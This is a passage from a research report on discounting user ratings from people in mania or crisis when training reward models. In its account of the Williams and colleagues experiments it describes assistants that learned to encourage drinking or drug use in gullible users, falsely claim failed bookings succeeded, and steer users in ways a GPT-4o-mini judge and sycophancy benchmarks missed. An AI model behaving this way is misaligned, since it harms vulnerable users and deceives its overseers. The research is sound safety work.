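Down-weighting flagged ratings hardly changes the blind model, because they are only 1% of its data. It achieves nothing for the model that sees context. Only the model that shrinks responds to the size of the weight.

Dropping only the thumbs-up leaves 200 thumbs-down, and the model that shrinks learns that users in crisis like validating replies less than other people do. This overcorrects, because 80% of the users in crisis approved. By the odds formula, giving each thumbs-up a weight of 1/6 would make the model that sees context learn exactly 40%. But a company could choose that weight only if it already knew that 40% was right, and then it would not need the ratings.

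The effect of down-weighting also depends on how many ratings the company has. With 100,000 flagged ratings instead of 1,000, a weight of 0.1 would leave the shrinking model at 76.4%, close to the full 80%. A weight that works in a small trial may therefore do very little at scale, while excluding flagged ratings removes their effect however many there are.

What the assistant learns depends on how validating replies score compared with the alternatives. Suppose the company also has 1,000 flagged ratings of replies that gently challenge the claim, that 50% of these ratings are thumbs-up, and that 60% of users elsewhere approve of such replies. At full weight, the shrinking model gives validation a score of 60% and challenge 55%. At a weight of 0.1, validation scores 43.6% and challenge 59.1%. Challenge scores higher at any weight below two-thirds.

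But if users in unflagged conversations also prefer validation, say by 60% to 40%, the validating reply stays ahead whatever weight the flagged ratings get, including zero. This may be the more realistic case, since adults not selected for distress rated sycophantic replies higher in experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

### Weights based on the detector's confidence

A graded weight avoids treating a doubtful flag like a certain one, but it may discount ratings very little if the probabilities are accurate. If 23% of flags for severe vulnerability are correct, as in the earlier example of detector precision, a flagged rating would get a weight of 0.77. In the worked example, that would lower the shrinking model's estimate from 60% to 57.4%.

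To discount flagged ratings more heavily, the company has to decide that training on a misleading rating does more harm than losing a good one. If it thinks the harm is ten times as great, it should exclude every conversation in which the probability of a misleading rating is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, even though most of the excluded ratings may be good.

A graded weight also cannot separate users whose conversations the detector scores the same. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 conversations a 20% probability of involving a crisis, and 200 of them do. If the 200 users in crisis approve of validation 80% of the time and the other 800 approve 40% of the time, the group's approval rate is 48%. Giving every rating a weight of 0.8 leaves that rate unchanged.

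### When the model cannot see the user's state

A reward model may pick up a user's state from the conversation, but it cannot do so when a manic user asks only about physics in fluent, ordinary prose. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information that affects ratings but is missing from the model's input. They prove that with hidden context, standard training on comparisons ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the others. Each comparison records which reply a person preferred but not how much was at stake.

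Their example is an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less often. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

The example can support arguments for and against discounting. Giving flagged ratings less weight reduces the influence of manic users who approve of replies that harm them. But people in distress are a minority with needs that most users don't share. If they are the main group who give a thumbs-up to replies with a helpline number, discounting their ratings makes the assistant less likely to offer one.

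Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require weights. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score, and a wide range suggests that raters disagree for a reason not recorded in the data. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The method detected the mixture, and marking down replies with a wide range of scores made the reward model much less likely to favor answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

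A company could use the same method to mark down validating replies that some users love and others dislike, without flagging anyone. It would not help with flattery that nearly everyone enjoys, because those scores would not vary much.

### What weights do in large networks

A large neural network can behave like the model that sees context, because it has enough parameters to fit every training example separately. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how much weights matter in such networks. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and made errors on one animal count up to 256 times as much as errors on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network called dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect. The result held when they mislabeled 5% of the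 training images, because the network could memorize those too.

L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the effect of the weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same difference on the same set of images. According to *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), stopping training early also preserves the effect of the weights, although this may not improve predictions on new data.

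Reward models usually train for only a few passes through their data, and *WildReward* makes just one. Byrd and Lipton trained a model to recognize paraphrases, a task for which developers typically use three or four passes, and the results under the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Down-weighting would therefore probably have some effect in an ordinary reward model, but the size of the effect would depend on the number of passes and the amount of regularization, which developers choose for other reasons. Two companies could both use a weight of 0.1 and discount flagged ratings to very different degrees.

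Removing examples was more dependable. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images of one animal, the network's predictions clearly shifted, even after long training. They removed examples by label, which is closer to dropping thumbs-up ratings than to discounting whole conversations. If a company kept a random tenth of its flagged ratings, about 80% of those would still be thumbs-up, and a model that sees context would learn the same preference from less data.

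A company could also apply the discount later, when it uses the reward model to train the assistant. At that stage it typically adds several rewards together, and it could shrink the one based on user ratings in flagged conversations:

total reward = g(x) × user-rating reward + other rewards

Suppose the user-rating reward favors a validating reply by 2 points, and the other rewards favor a challenging reply by 1 point. With g = 1, the validating reply wins by 1 point. With g = 0.1, the challenging reply wins by 0.8. Here g does not cancel out, because the other rewards keep their full strength. The method works only if those rewards favor better replies in these conversations, but the Anthropic reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested was roughly neutral between disempowering replies and others. The company would have to run the detector on the conversations it uses to train the assistant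 as well as on the rated ones.

### Published ways to weight by reliability

Researchers have proposed several ways to give unreliable ratings less weight. Their definitions of "unreliable" vary, and most do not cover a manic user who sincerely likes a harmful reply.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, try to find users who aren't paying attention. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. They suggest drawing the two replies from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's reply more often, while careless users choose at random:

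P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7, a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time has an η of 0.5. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users. The company then trains only on comparisons from users whose estimated attentiveness is above a threshold. Cai and Li report that this improves the model.

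A person with a fixed delusion does not choose at random. If the stronger model is also the more flattering one, this user will choose it nearly every time and look attentive. If the weaker model flatters more, the user will look careless, and the filter will remove all of their comparisons, including sensible ones about spreadsheets. Cai and Li also assume in their main analysis that μ is the same for everyone. People who mostly discuss unusual subjects may have a different μ, which the filter could mistake for carelessness. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account. Either way, the company needs a history of each user's choices, which discounting by conversation does not require.

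Ghafouri and colleagues look for inconsistency instead. One annotator in their data rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This test would miss a user with a fixed delusion, whose ratings may be perfectly consistent. The researchers also found that inconsistent annotators tend to err toward leniency. Annotators with above-average consistency rated content about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, so removing the others makes the data stricter as well as less noisy. The researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting ratings by consistency improves reward models.

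In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) look for labels that seem wrong. They trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic comparisons, in different orders, and averaged the models' score gaps between the preferred and rejected replies for each comparison. In about 25% of comparisons, the rejected reply scored higher on average. GPT-4, judging the comparisons independently, agreed with the original label 16% of the time in the group with the lowest average gaps and 96% of the time in the group with the highest.

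Wang and colleagues then soften or reverse the doubtful labels. If p is the model's probability for the reply that the annotator preferred, the softened loss is

−(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p)

Setting α = 1 reverses the label. Softening changes the model's training target, which weighting the conversation does not, so it works even in a model that receives context as input. In the worked example, a company could treat each flagged thumbs-up as half a thumbs-up and half a thumbs-down. The model that receives context would then learn 40% instead of 80%.

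It is hard to know which labels to soften because the ten reward models are trained on the same data they are used to check. If most ratings in conversations about cosmic missions favor validation, the models may learn to favor it too, and then classify the ratings from the few users who preferred a challenge as mistakes.

*WildReward* has the closest published equivalent of a selective weight. The researchers used a language model to find user complaints about justified refusals, and corrected that feedback. They changed about 572 of some 186,000 examples, or 0.3%. To measure the effect, they trained one reward model with the correction and one without.

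| Benchmark task | Accuracy without the correction | Accuracy with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring a refusal when the request is sensitive | 28.5% | 90.4% |
| Preferring a helpful answer when the request is harmless | 97.0% | 72.0% |

The corrected model was better balanced overall, but it refused too often. A company that corrected ratings of validating replies could produce a similar side effect, such as an assistant that challenges people who are simply excited about a new job. The experiment also shows that a very small share of the data can have a large effect when it all concerns one kind of reply. Flagged ratings could therefore be important even if they make up only 1% of all ratings.

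### Judging the reply instead of the user

Weights on whole conversations often cancel out, so a company that wants to change what the reward model learns from these conversations has to make some judgment about which replies are good. It could discount a thumbs-up only when the reply confirms a delusion, and a thumbs-down only when the reply handles the delusion well. A thumbs-down from a user who disliked being flattered would then still count. But if the company keeps only the ratings that agree with its own view, the reward model will learn that view and almost nothing from users about which replies are good.

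The judgments also have to be fairly accurate. Suppose that users in flagged conversations again approve of 80% of validating replies and 50% of challenging ones. A judge labels each reply as validating or challenging, and the company discards every thumbs-up on a reply labeled validating but keeps the other ratings. If the judge is right 75% of the time, a model that sees context learns an approval rate of 50% for validating replies and 43% for challenging ones, so it still favors validation. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the rates are 29% and 47%. Challenging replies get the higher rate only if the judge is right more than 80% of the time.

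Clinicians may not reach that level. Those OpenAI consulted agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. If each reply has one right answer and the clinicians make independent mistakes, each is right about 82–87% of the time, which is just enough. Some of their agreement could also be due to chance. If half the replies were desirable, two people guessing would agree 50% of the time, and 74% agreement would give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.48. If 80% of the replies were desirable, kappa would be only 0.19.

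Psychiatrists may also disagree about the right answer. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. Even after the psychiatrists had practiced with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. One psychiatrist mainly asked whether a reply could hurt someone, another whether it would keep the person engaged and seeking help, and the third whether it suited the person's culture and was clear about the limits of AI. On empathy and validation, the most lenient psychiatrist averaged 1.2 points higher than the strictest on a five-point scale.

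Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the experts holds. The experts disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and disagreement was also high for replies that risked colluding with delusions. A company would most want to correct users' ratings in these cases.

More specific questions produce more agreement. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, 2026) had clinicians fill in a 30-item form on 90 simulated conversations, many of which involved suicide risk. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, 2026) asked seven yes-or-no questions about 64 replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. A 2026 study in Nature Medicine tested nine chatbots with simulated users who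 had various mental health problems, and 27 clinicians rated a sample of the replies for safety, according to the study's published *Peer Review File*.

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Empathy and validation, on a five-point scale | 0.20 |
| *Peer Review File* | 27 clinicians | How concerning a reply was | 0.31 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians | Handling of suicide risk, with a 30-item form | 0.77 |
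| Reese and colleagues | 2 raters without specialist training | Seven yes-or-no questions about replies to psychosis | 0.80 |

In each case 1 means perfect agreement, but the studies used different statistics, so small differences between rows mean little. The six clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues worked for Spring Health, which developed the form, and had trained on it together. Clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

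AI judges can apply such questions at scale. The judge that Bentley and colleagues tested reached 0.81 agreement with their clinicians' consensus. Reese and colleagues tested three judges, and the best reached 0.75 agreement with the consensus of the clinicians in their study. A majority vote of the three did no better, at 0.74.

### When validation is appropriate

High agreement does not show that the questions are the right ones. Reese and colleagues developed theirs with clinical psychologists and psychiatrists. They count a reply as unsafe if it either validates or challenges a delusion. They reason that a challenge is unlikely to help and may send the user looking for evidence to defend the belief. They also count practical advice as unsafe, because nobody has shown that language models can safely advise people with psychosis.

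OpenAI, which also consulted clinicians, published an example of a good reply that breaks two of these rules. The user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear, then says "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts" and suggests breathing and grounding exercises. A company that discounted ratings by the criteria of Reese and colleagues would discard a grateful user's thumbs-up for this reply. But under Tahseen's labeling scheme, annotators would favor the reply because it challenges a distorted account.

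All three positions reject confirming the false belief, so a thumbs-up for a reply that does so is the easiest to justify discounting. But one reviewer in the *Peer Review File* pointed out that emotional validation is fundamental to good therapy for psychosis, as is normalization, which means helping people see their experiences as less strange and frightening. Such therapy tries to reduce what causes the person distress rather than argue with the belief. The researchers agreed, and added to their article that validation, reassurance and normalization "are not inherently unsafe and can be therapeutic tools". They are concerned about uses that endorse harmful beliefs, discourage people from seeking help or increase dependence.

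Bentley and colleagues make a similar distinction for suicide risk. Their form gives higher scores to replies that validate the user's experience without reinforcing suicidal thinking, and it lists both invalidating and over-validating the user as potentially harmful. A rule that discounted every thumbs-up for a warm reply would therefore remove some of the best feedback for teaching an assistant to comfort people.

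The same words can also help one person and harm another. The reviewer gave the example of people who have recovered from psychosis and fear a relapse, some of whom watch for symptoms so anxiously that the anxiety raises their risk. Telling such a person that one bad night is nothing to worry about may be good care, but the same reply could be dangerous for someone who has not slept for four nights and feels wonderful. Repeated reassurance can also become harmful, as when someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks the same question for the tenth time.

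A judge that reads only the reply will get many of these cases wrong, so it needs the conversation too, and sometimes earlier ones.

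## Checking what the filter does to the trained model

A company can flag the right conversations, choose sensible weights and still end up with an assistant that harms people in crisis. To find out whether the filter helps, it would have to train one assistant with the filter and one without, then compare how they treat people in crisis. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The closest experiment filtered out harmful replies instead of vulnerable users' ratings.

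### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current version of the assistant replied to thousands of new opening messages.
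2. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. A method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

The next round used the updated assistant, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising. The method trains the assistant directly on single ratings, so the experiment had no separate reward model.

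| Task | What the simulated user brings | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A wish to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A request for a ticket or a table, when the booking tool always fails | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on an action | Doubts about trying something risky for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks so that the user goes ahead |
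| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model gave almost no harmful replies, except sometimes in the advice task, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The same thing happened with three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model.

### Harm aimed at 2% of users

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy conversations, so they divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behavior, and the others did not. The assistant also received notes that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot therapist, and the others as independent.

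Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The harm to gameable users showed little sign of decreasing as their share shrank. This is expected, because an assistant that can tell the groups apart gets the most approval by treating them differently.

In one example, a model trained with 10% gameable users gives different advice depending on the notes about the user. A restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether to take some to get through the week's shifts. The model recommends a small hit if the notes describe the owner as overly dependent on the chatbot. If they describe someone willing to examine how addiction affects their family, it praises the three clean days and challenges the idea that the drug is necessary.

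The assistant learned to target gameable users without being told who was gullible. In follow-up runs where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues varied the clues that identified them. When they removed the notes and made the messages hard to tell apart, the assistant struggled with single messages but had no trouble once the conversation had two turns. When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to target people who liked red faster than it had learned to target the gullible. When the opening messages were identical, it had to infer the user's type from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

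In the last result, when the assistant could not reliably tell the groups apart, some of the harm from misleading ratings reached users who had never rewarded the harmful behavior.

### Four filters on harmful replies

Williams and colleagues then tried to remove bad examples before each round of training. They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto the harmful ones. They tested four versions:

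- A general instruction to decide whether the assistant's behavior was harmful.
- The same decision guided by a written set of principles.
- A harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2.
- The general instruction again, but with vetoed conversations used as negative examples instead of discarded.

The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best, and combining them removed some of their advantages. Their failures had two different causes.

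In therapy talk and political questions, the judge recognized harmful conversations well, and those it let through were mostly harmless. The assistant trained on them still learned to produce harmful replies, and Williams and colleagues conclude that borderline examples were enough to cause this. Suppose a gameable user gives 5 points to a reply that warns against gambling, 6 to a neutral one and 7 to one that sympathizes with the urge to gamble. A judge may reasonably pass all three, but the scores still teach the assistant that replies closer to encouragement earn more approval, and it could extend that pattern to encouraging gambling openly.

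In the booking and advice tasks, the judge missed much of the harm, even though the researchers had let it see the failed booking attempts and had told it explicitly that hiding an error from the user was deception. The filter stopped the assistant from claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the assistant began to steer users away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. A user would eventually discover that a booking had not been made, but might never notice the steering.

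These results are a warning for companies that plan to discount a thumbs-up only when the reply confirms a delusion. Those companies would still train the assistant on ratings for replies that come close to confirming one, which may be enough to teach it to confirm delusions outright.

### Safety data and benchmarks that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues also mixed ordinary safety training into each round, using two public datasets that compare good and bad replies, one from Anthropic and the other called PKU-SafeRLHF. This material did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

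Standard tests would not have alerted a developer to the harm. The researchers ran two sycophancy benchmarks, which check whether a model changes its answers or its feedback to suit the user's stated opinion, and one benchmark for toxic language. Training on gameable feedback often had no effect on the scores. When 2% of users in therapy talk were gameable, the scores were the same as the original model's. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores, but the assistant still harmed gameable users.

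A benchmark of ordinary questions contains few of the cues that trigger the harmful behavior. The behavior carried over from one task to another in some runs, and the assistant trained to give bad advice also lied about bookings, but too little carried over to show up in general tests.

### How much the simulation can show

Nobody appears to have published a replication of this experiment, with real or simulated users. Running it with real users would mean deliberately training an assistant to exploit some of them.

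The simulated users may reward bad behavior more readily than real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated conversations and found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less so. Simulated users also started out highly sycophantic and escalated, whereas real users' sycophancy rose only gently. The paper measured what users wrote, not how they rated replies, but its results give reason to doubt that simulated users would object to a flattering assistant as often as real users would.

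The training was also harsher than a company's usually is. Except in the runs with safety data, the assistant learned only from user approval, whereas Meta and OpenAI combine it with other rewards. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of users behave like the simulated ones. This is a fair defense of the claim that targeting can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

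### Removing users instead of replies

Excluding all ratings from gameable users would probably have worked better in therapy talk than the vetoes did. It would have removed these users' borderline conversations that got past the judge. The remaining ratings would have come from users who disliked encouragement of harmful behavior, so nothing would have trained the assistant to give it. Williams and colleagues did not run this test, although their simulator specified exactly which users were gameable.

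Exclusion would not have helped in the booking task. Every user there was gameable because none of them could see that the booking had failed, and even a healthy person will give a thumbs-up to a false confirmation they can't check. A filter based on distress, mania or dependency can only correct ratings that mislead because of the user's state.

A real detector would also miss some people. If 2% of ratings come from vulnerable users who reward harmful replies, and the detector catches 90% of those ratings, about 0.2% of the remaining ratings will come from this group. With the 76% recall that Moore and colleagues' model reached on random messages, the share would be about 0.5%. Both are below the smallest share that Williams and colleagues tested, so we can't tell from their experiment whether such a filter would prevent targeting.

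A small remainder could still do harm. In a million ratings, 0.2% is about 2,000, and the number of examples may matter more than their share. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to make a model spread false information.

The detector's misses are dangerous when the assistant can still recognize the users involved. If their messages look just like everyone else's, the assistant can't target them, and when such users are rare, encouraging harm would lose it more approval than it gained. The runs with favorite colors suggest that the assistant could recognize users the detector misses, because the detector looks for signs of illness, while the assistant can learn from any detail that goes with generous ratings. Someone in a fluent, cheerful manic episode might pass the detector and still be easy for the assistant to identify.

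### The gap that exclusion leaves

A reward model trained without ratings from people in crisis has to extrapolate from other conversations, especially in the cases where a mistake could do the most damage.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain why this is difficult. A reward model can predict preferences for replies it has never seen, as long as the data contain similar combinations of features. When different kinds of people rate different kinds of conversation, the condition is

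0 < P(z | c) < 1

Here z is any combination of features of the conversation and the replies, and c is the type of rater. Every type of rater must have some chance of rating every combination. To correct for mania, a company needs to know how a person with sound judgment would rate replies in a manic conversation. But the people who write such conversations are mostly manic, so the data contain few such ratings, and exclusion removes any that the detector flags. Down-weighting keeps the conversations in the data, but most of the ratings still come from manic people.

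To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used existing comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The two groups had also written different kinds of prompts, so the researchers used synthetic labels to supply the missing combinations, such as how a rater concerned with helpfulness would judge replies to a harmful request. When the training data contained none of these combinations, all three reward models predicted them with just under 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose as the researchers added more of them. When the data included some, the model designed to ignore the type of prompt did better than the others.

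Another of their experiments is closer to the validation problem. They trained reward models on replies scored separately for truthfulness and for following instructions, and varied how strongly the two scores were correlated. They then tested the models on new replies with the same correlation, and on replies where the two scores were negatively correlated.

| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy, same pattern | Accuracy, opposite pattern |
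|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

In everyday conversations, a reply that agrees with the user is often also correct and kind. A reward model trained only on these conversations may not learn which of the three qualities people value. When a user claims to have a cosmic mission, agreement is no longer correct, and the model has to score replies whose qualities it has rarely seen apart. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem, because accuracy hardly changed on conversations where the three qualities occur together.

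At Meta, Nie and colleagues trained the twelfth version of their chat characters hard against a reward model based on user conversations. That reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range of 50–65%. A second reward model, based on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time, and measured engagement in live use fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the characters into areas where the reward model's confidence was low, and they now treat a large gap between the two models' results as a warning. A company that filters user feedback could watch for the same gap between reward models trained with and without the filter.

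A reward model starts out as a language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that values from the original training text persist in it, although enough preference data can narrow the differences between models. If the filter leaves few ratings from crisis conversations, the scores for replies in those conversations may depend largely on the starting model. Two companies could apply the same filter and get different results because they began with different models.

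Leaving a gap in the ratings may still be better than training on misleading ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct behaved well in therapy conversations until it was trained on feedback from simulated users, and the Anthropic reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested was roughly neutral on disempowering replies. The gap is most dangerous when ratings from other conversations train the assistant to flatter.

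Clean ratings also can't remove a habit that the assistant picks up from the conversation. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the assistant copied the style of earlier messages. An assistant might adopt a user's grandiose tone in the same way, even if nobody had given it a thumbs-up for doing so.

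### Reward models that react to a user's profile

If reward models respond unpredictably to signs of distress, a developer can't assume that extrapolation will be safe. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) tested three public reward models on 127 questions about opinions and everyday dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote one answer to each question. The reward models scored that answer once with no information about the user and six more times with different psychological profiles placed before the question. The table gives the change in score as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation.

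| Reward model | Distressed, vulnerable profile | Range across all six profiles |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 to +0.77 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −0.89 to −1.16 |
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.02 to −1.12 |

One reward model scored the same answer higher when the user was distressed, while the other two scored it lower. Harry and colleagues conclude that whether an assistant learns to favor vulnerable users or neglect them depends on an accidental choice of reward model.

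The results support a weaker conclusion. Every profile moved each model's scores in the same direction, and Skywork's scores were almost the same for a confident, ambitious user as for a distressed one, so much of the effect may come from adding any profile at all. The experiment also had only one reply per question, so it can't show whether distress changes which reply scores highest or only shifts all the scores together.

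A shift in the overall level of scores can still matter when developers use them to select training examples. Nie and colleagues keep a reply for fine-tuning only if its score passes a fixed threshold, so a reward model that marked down every reply to distressed users would push those users' conversations out of the data. They had a similar problem when they selected difficult prompts by lowest average score. Longer conversations scored lower regardless of quality, and role-play and romantic prompts appeared four times as often as they should have.

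The profiles also bore little resemblance to a person in a real crisis. Each listed personality scores, values and attitudes to risk, and the questions included whether to tell someone they have food in their teeth. No user wrote about sleeplessness or a secret mission, and none of the six profiles described mania. Harry and colleagues show that reward models can react to a description of a user, but they do not show how the models react to what a person in crisis writes.

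Harry and colleagues built the profiles from 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, three posts each from different communities. About 73% of the variation in expressed psychology was between posts by the same person, and 27% was between people. This supports discounting single conversations instead of whole accounts. But the 73% includes measurement error, which may be large. GPT-4o filled in personality questionnaires for the posters using two different readings of each post, and the average correlation between the two on the same trait was just 0.06. Harry and colleagues argue that noise can't explain the result, because both methods gave nearly the same split and detected expected patterns, such as more concern with security in posts about personal finance.

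### What could replace the missing ratings

Expert judgments are the most direct replacement for the discounted feedback. *TherapyGym* (2026) trained a therapy chatbot with simulated patients, using scores for clinical skill and safety as the reward. Human judges' skill scores rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and their safety-violation scores fell from 0.38 to 0.20. Such a reward can therefore improve behavior considerably without making it safe. A general assistant would need judgments about a wider range of conversations, including many in which the user never asks for therapy.

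A company could also ask users to rate the same replies again some weeks later. Someone who has recovered from a manic episode may judge a reply very differently, and their new rating would supply what the filtered data lacks, a judgment of a crisis conversation by the same person in a different state. But people who are still unwell may give the same rating as before, and the people the reply harmed most may not come back. The company would also have to keep the conversation linked to the person, who could find it distressing to reread.

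### A test of the filter

To test the filter properly, a company would train several versions of the same assistant that differ only in their user ratings.

| Version | User ratings in the reward data | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | All | How the assistant behaves without the filter |
| Filtered | All except those from flagged conversations | The effect of the filter |
| Random removal | All except an equal number from unflagged conversations on similar topics | The effect of losing data |
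| No user ratings | None | Whether user ratings help at all |
| Filled | Filtered, plus expert judgments of flagged conversations | Whether the gap matters |

Without the version with random removal, a company could mistake the effect of having less data for the effect of the filter. It should also train each version more than once, because two runs on the same data can turn out differently. Each version should be trained at more than one weight for the user-based reward, since testing a single weight could miss a problem. Han and colleagues saw repeated farewells at their higher weight for Love reactions but not at the moderate one.

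The company would then compare the versions on conversations not used in training, with separate results for four groups: crises that the detector flags, crises that it misses, conversations that it flags by mistake, and ordinary conversations. A single average would barely reflect even a large increase in harm to vulnerable users. If 1 conversation in 300 involves severe vulnerability, and harmful replies in those conversations rise from 5% to 50%, the overall rate goes up by only 0.15 percentage points. The wrongly flagged group would show whether bereaved users or writers of dark fiction now get worse replies, and the ordinary group would show whether the assistant has become too quick to challenge people.

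Testing the reward models first makes sense because it takes less compute than training a full assistant. For each conversation, the company could compare the scores for a reply that confirms a false belief and a reply that acknowledges the feeling without confirming the belief. The gap between the two scores would steer training.

Tests of the assistant need long conversations. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to fifteen models. The messages came from an invented user who slides from odd experiences into psychosis. Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each recommended professional help on day 3 and never again, so a test that ended that day would have made them look much better than they were. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the situation as clinical from day 21, but never advised the user to step away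 from the chatbot. These models are no longer current, and each had only one conversation, so the rankings matter less than how much behavior changed over the month.

A fixed script makes comparisons fair because every version of the model receives the same messages. But the scripted user can't become more confident when the assistant agrees, which is how the harm may develop. A simulated user can, because it responds to the assistant. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) built one from 516 psychotherapy cases. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees rated it the most authentic of the simulators they tried, and it exposed safety failures in long conversations with vulnerable users. A company could use both methods and check the results against real conversations from people who agreed to share them.

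Clinicians and people who have lived through mania, psychosis or dependency on a chatbot should judge the replies together. Clinicians can recognize when a reply increases a risk, while people who have been through it may know better which words would have made them listen or end the chat. Neither group should know which version of the model produced each reply.

The judges also need precise questions. In the study by Sterna and colleagues, four trained psychology students at first barely agreed on whether a model had told the user to stop talking to it, scoring 0.17 where 1 is perfect agreement. After the researchers separated advice to leave the chatbot from advice to see a professional, two coders agreed on whether the model had advised leaving in 95.3% of a sample.

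Several people should judge each reply, because single opinions can hide a real improvement. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same pairs of replies. When they checked a reward model against one randomly chosen opinion per pair, its accuracy was close to 59% both before and after training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to 71%. But a test of the filter should report disputed cases separately instead of discarding them, because the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed most about some of the riskiest replies.

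The test would be large but manageable. A company would need about 430 conversations per version in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful replies from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 2,300 to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. AI judges could do much of the rating, but people would have to check samples from every group, because the judge that Williams and colleagues used missed the subtler steering.

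If the filtered version does better in crisis conversations than both the unfiltered version and the one with ratings removed at random, and no worse in other conversations, the company has good evidence that the filter works. If the version trained without user ratings does just as well, there may be little reason to train on them at all. If the filtered version becomes less likely to offer a helpline number, the company has discarded ratings that it needed.

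Live trials cannot replace this test. Meta compares new versions of its characters over one week and judges them mainly by engagement, so a version that makes users dependent would look successful.

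## Whether discounting these ratings is paternalistic or silences vulnerable users

Even if a model trained on filtered ratings passes every test, the filter could still wrong the people whose ratings it drops. A company that discounts a rating is deciding that the user was, at that moment, a poor judge of what the assistant had just told them. One objection is that this is paternalistic, because the company overrides people's choices for their own good. Another is that it silences people who already have trouble getting others to believe them. The strength of either objection depends on what a rating is.

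### Evidence, a vote or a wish
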